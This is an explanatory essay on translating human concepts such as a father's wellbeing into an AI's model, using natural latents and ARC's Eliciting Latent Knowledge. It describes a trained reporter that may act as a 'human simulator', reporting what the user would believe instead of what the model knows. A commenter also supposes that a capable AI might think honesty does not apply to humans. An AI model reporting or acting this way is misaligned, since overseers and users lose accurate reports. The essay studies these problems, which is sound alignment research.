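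The theorem assumes that Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, so it must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If Alice's variable can be read off either of them separately, it is something they have in common, so Bob's variable must determine it. This redundancy condition is also necessary. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, since each trivially explains what the two share, and Alice's variable can be a function of each only if it satisfies redundancy. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observations, each variable determines the other.

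The result still holds approximately if the two conditions are slightly violated. If either observation alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ (1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss), and Bob's variable fails mediation by at most ε_med bits, then his variable leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this. The two batches usually have the same majority side, and the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side of the first. Any variable that fully explains why the batches are alike, such as the coin's bias, must therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

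The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on the choice of observations, as the example of Ana's father shows. Suppose the observations are two phone calls in one week. W satisfies mediation if the tone of each call depends only on W. But a single call leaves 0.70 bits of uncertainty about W on average, so the bound is 1.4 bits. W has only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Now suppose that he has a chronic condition that is either good or poor for a whole year, and the observations are the 26 calls in the first half and the 26 in the second. Either half alone leaves less than 0.002 bits of uncertainty about his condition, so any model that explains why the halves are alike determines it almost perfectly. The theorem therefore gives a stronger guarantee for lasting conditions than for a single bad week.

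The natural latents approach doesn't cover hidden suffering if the observations are phone calls, since no number of calls would distinguish the suffering from a good week. It also doesn't cover variables that leave no traces, such as rightful ownership. In the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter noted that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine.

Translation may also preserve a variable but lose the person's reason for caring about it. Suppose the man with the incense believes that his ancestors' anger causes the creaking in his attic and the rattling in his cellar. The two noises always occur together, and the assistant knows that both come from the wind. "My ancestors are angry" is then a natural latent over the noises, and the theorem guarantees that the assistant can translate it. The translation is "the wind is blowing". If the man wants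 his ancestors to be happy, an assistant that acted on this translation would put up a windbreak.

### How close is close enough?

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Their explanations can be very different, and they can disagree about everything else. Approximate agreement is not enough, which makes the theorem less useful. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample.

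Suppose a channel transmits a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, so for her the natural latent is the whole message. Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and its output is unrelated to its input, so for him the natural latent is empty. If each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, then by the usual measure only about 50 bits of evidence separate their predictions, but their latents differ by a million bits.

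Some commenters didn't see this as a defect, because a short piece of decisive evidence often should change how someone divides up the world. One also suggested that a realistic agent would keep the two theories separate and give each its own concepts. An addition to the post describes how to construct latents whose predictions stay close when the agents' predictions do, though the bound weakens as the number of observed variables grows. The example still shows a risk for value learning, because the person's model and the AI's may match on almost every observation and still differ on what there is to care about.

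Two posts from 2026 connect natural latents with older results in information theory. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* shows that a little noise can eliminate an exact natural latent. If two people see the same fair coin toss, they share 1 bit of information, and both can determine it with certainty. If one of them sees an unrelated toss 1% of the time, their observations still share 0.955 bits, but no informative variable remains that both can determine with certainty.

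*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* therefore asks how small the errors can be. Call what a second observation adds about Λ, once the first is known, the *remainder*. For any two observations and any Λ, the two remainders satisfy

remainder₁ + remainder₂ = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

where I stands for shared information. The last term is the mediation error. For two calls in one week, the right-hand side is 0.49 − 0.10 + 0 = 0.39 bits, or about 0.19 bits for each call. When the observations follow a normal distribution and are very highly correlated, but not identical, a variable that explains everything they share has a remainder of almost half a bit. Allowing some mediation error reduces the larger of the two errors to about a fifth of a bit, but no further.

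The post concludes that an AI's version of any concept it shares with us will differ slightly from ours. This may matter less than it sounds. If Alice and Bob each roll the same loaded die many times, Bob's rolls add about half a bit to what Alice knows about its bias, however many times she has rolled it. But if she already knows the bias to three decimal places, that half bit only reduces a tiny uncertainty by a factor of about 1.4. For a variable with two values, such as the father's chronic condition, the added information approaches zero as the calls accumulate. The post leaves open how much information would be added for the concepts people care about most.

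### Reporting what the AI knows

We could ask the AI questions instead of translating its whole model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described this approach and its main obstacle in its December 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the assistant's model can detect that Ana's father is hiding an illness. Its developers train a *reporter*, a program that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is he well?" They want a *direct translator*, which reports what the model represents about the father, but they may get a *human simulator*, which infers and reports what Ana would believe from the evidence she has.

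In 100 typical weeks, the call is cheerful in 60 and gloomy in 40. He is unwell in 15 of the cheerful weeks and well in five of the gloomy ones. Ana says he is well exactly when the call is cheerful, so she is wrong in 20 weeks. We assume the assistant's model is always right.

| Source of the training answers | Direct translator matches | Human simulator matches |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, after the call | 80 | 100 |
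| Ana, after reading an accurate medical report | 100 | 100 |

Training on Ana's ordinary answers favours the human simulator. Training on answers she gives after reading medical reports doesn't rule the simulator out, because a simulator that takes the reports into account will predict those answers perfectly. The two reporters now differ only in weeks when the medical report is misleading too. Better evidence makes such weeks rarer, but Ana still can't supply the right answer in them.

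This is the main failure of any method that judges a reporter only by its answers. Preferring simple programs might help, because a human simulator needs a model of Ana. But an assistant that talks to her every day will already have one, and a direct translator may need a complicated rule to convert the model's variables into her terms. Developers could also inspect how the reporter produces its answers and reward it for using the model's representation of the father instead of its representation of Ana, but they would need to be able to tell the two representations apart inside the model.

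*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) runs a controlled test of a related difficulty. The researchers train a program to extract concepts from a language model's internal activity, using texts in which pairs of concepts occur together more and more often. They then check whether the program has found the real concept or only the correlation. A learner has the same problem when "he is well" and "Ana thinks he is well" occur together in nearly every week. The researchers generate the texts from artificial grammars because they need to know which concepts are present to score the result. A learner's estimate of a father's wellbeing can't be scored this way, because nobody has the correct answers to compare it with.

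The two reporters differ most when a variable refers to nothing. If the man with the incense asks whether his ancestors are content, a direct translator has nothing to report, but a human simulator can still report what he would conclude from a quiet night.

### If wellbeing is missing, or there are several kinds

Perhaps wellbeing resembles depression, and the assistant's model contains only pain, sleep, company and the links between them. The statistician Brian Everitt took this view of hidden variables in general, writing in 1984 that they "will never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables" (quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*, 2010). He still thought they could be useful as stand-ins for the concepts in a scientist's theory. But Ana's reason for valuing her father's wellbeing isn't that it summarises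 correlations. If it turns out to be a summary, she may have to decide which of the things it summarises she cares about.

De Blanc's method would not show her that a decision was needed, because it assigns a value to every state in the new model whether or not the old concept fits. Suppose calls are cheerful in 50% of weeks when the father is comfortable but lonely, and in 70% of weeks when he has company but is in pain. The part of the criterion that matches observations would pull the translated values towards 1/3 and 2/3, making company worth more than comfort. In an earlier example, Ana would pay 180 euros for comfort and 60 for company, but the method has access only to how he sounds on calls, not to what she would pay.

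Natural latents handle a missing variable better. If Ana's concept satisfies redundancy, and the assistant's variables together explain what her observations have in common, those variables determine her concept even if no single one matches it. If her concept doesn't satisfy redundancy, the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation, though one may exist.

Wellbeing can have several versions because different observations have different natural latents. The latent shared by pain diaries from two halves of a year might be comfort, while the one shared by two sets of visitor records might be company. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* starts from a similar question about what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. It proves that a variable that is robustly natural over a mixture of situations is also natural in each of them. So a variable that was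 robustly natural over healthy and sick people together would be natural in each group. But finding a natural variable in each group does not show that the two variables are the same.

A direct translator would also need someone to decide what the question means. If the father is comfortable but lonely, "Is he well?" has no single answer in the assistant's model, and the most informative reply reports both facts. A human simulator would hide this ambiguity by giving the answer Ana would have given.

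Researchers have done little to test these ideas on the concepts that matter most to people. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, argues that work on natural latents keeps using gases, dogs and trees as examples, and seldom covers friendship or goodness. It proposes a set of examples to work through in detail, beginning with balls, oranges and an enclosed gas, then dogs, and finally monogamy and consciousness. It doesn't yet include the results.

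The replies suggest why the later examples will be harder. One commenter doubted that even "chair" is natural in the same sense as "dog", because what chairs share is that one person can sit on them. Another gave honesty as an example and asked whether setting a poisoned ant trap is dishonest to the ants. If honesty applies only between agents who deal with each other as rough equals, a far more capable AI might understand the concept perfectly but not think it applies to us. A third replied that words such as "honesty" and "flourishing" include a judgement that something is good.

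That last point applies to wellbeing. Suppose Ana counts her father's week as good if he is free of pain, and he counts it as good if he has worked on his book. They predict the same things about his weeks, but whether one of them counts a week as good doesn't determine whether the other does. Two natural latents over the same observations would determine each other, so at least one of their concepts of a good week is not natural over those observations. An assistant could predict everything that happens to him and still not know which concept to use.
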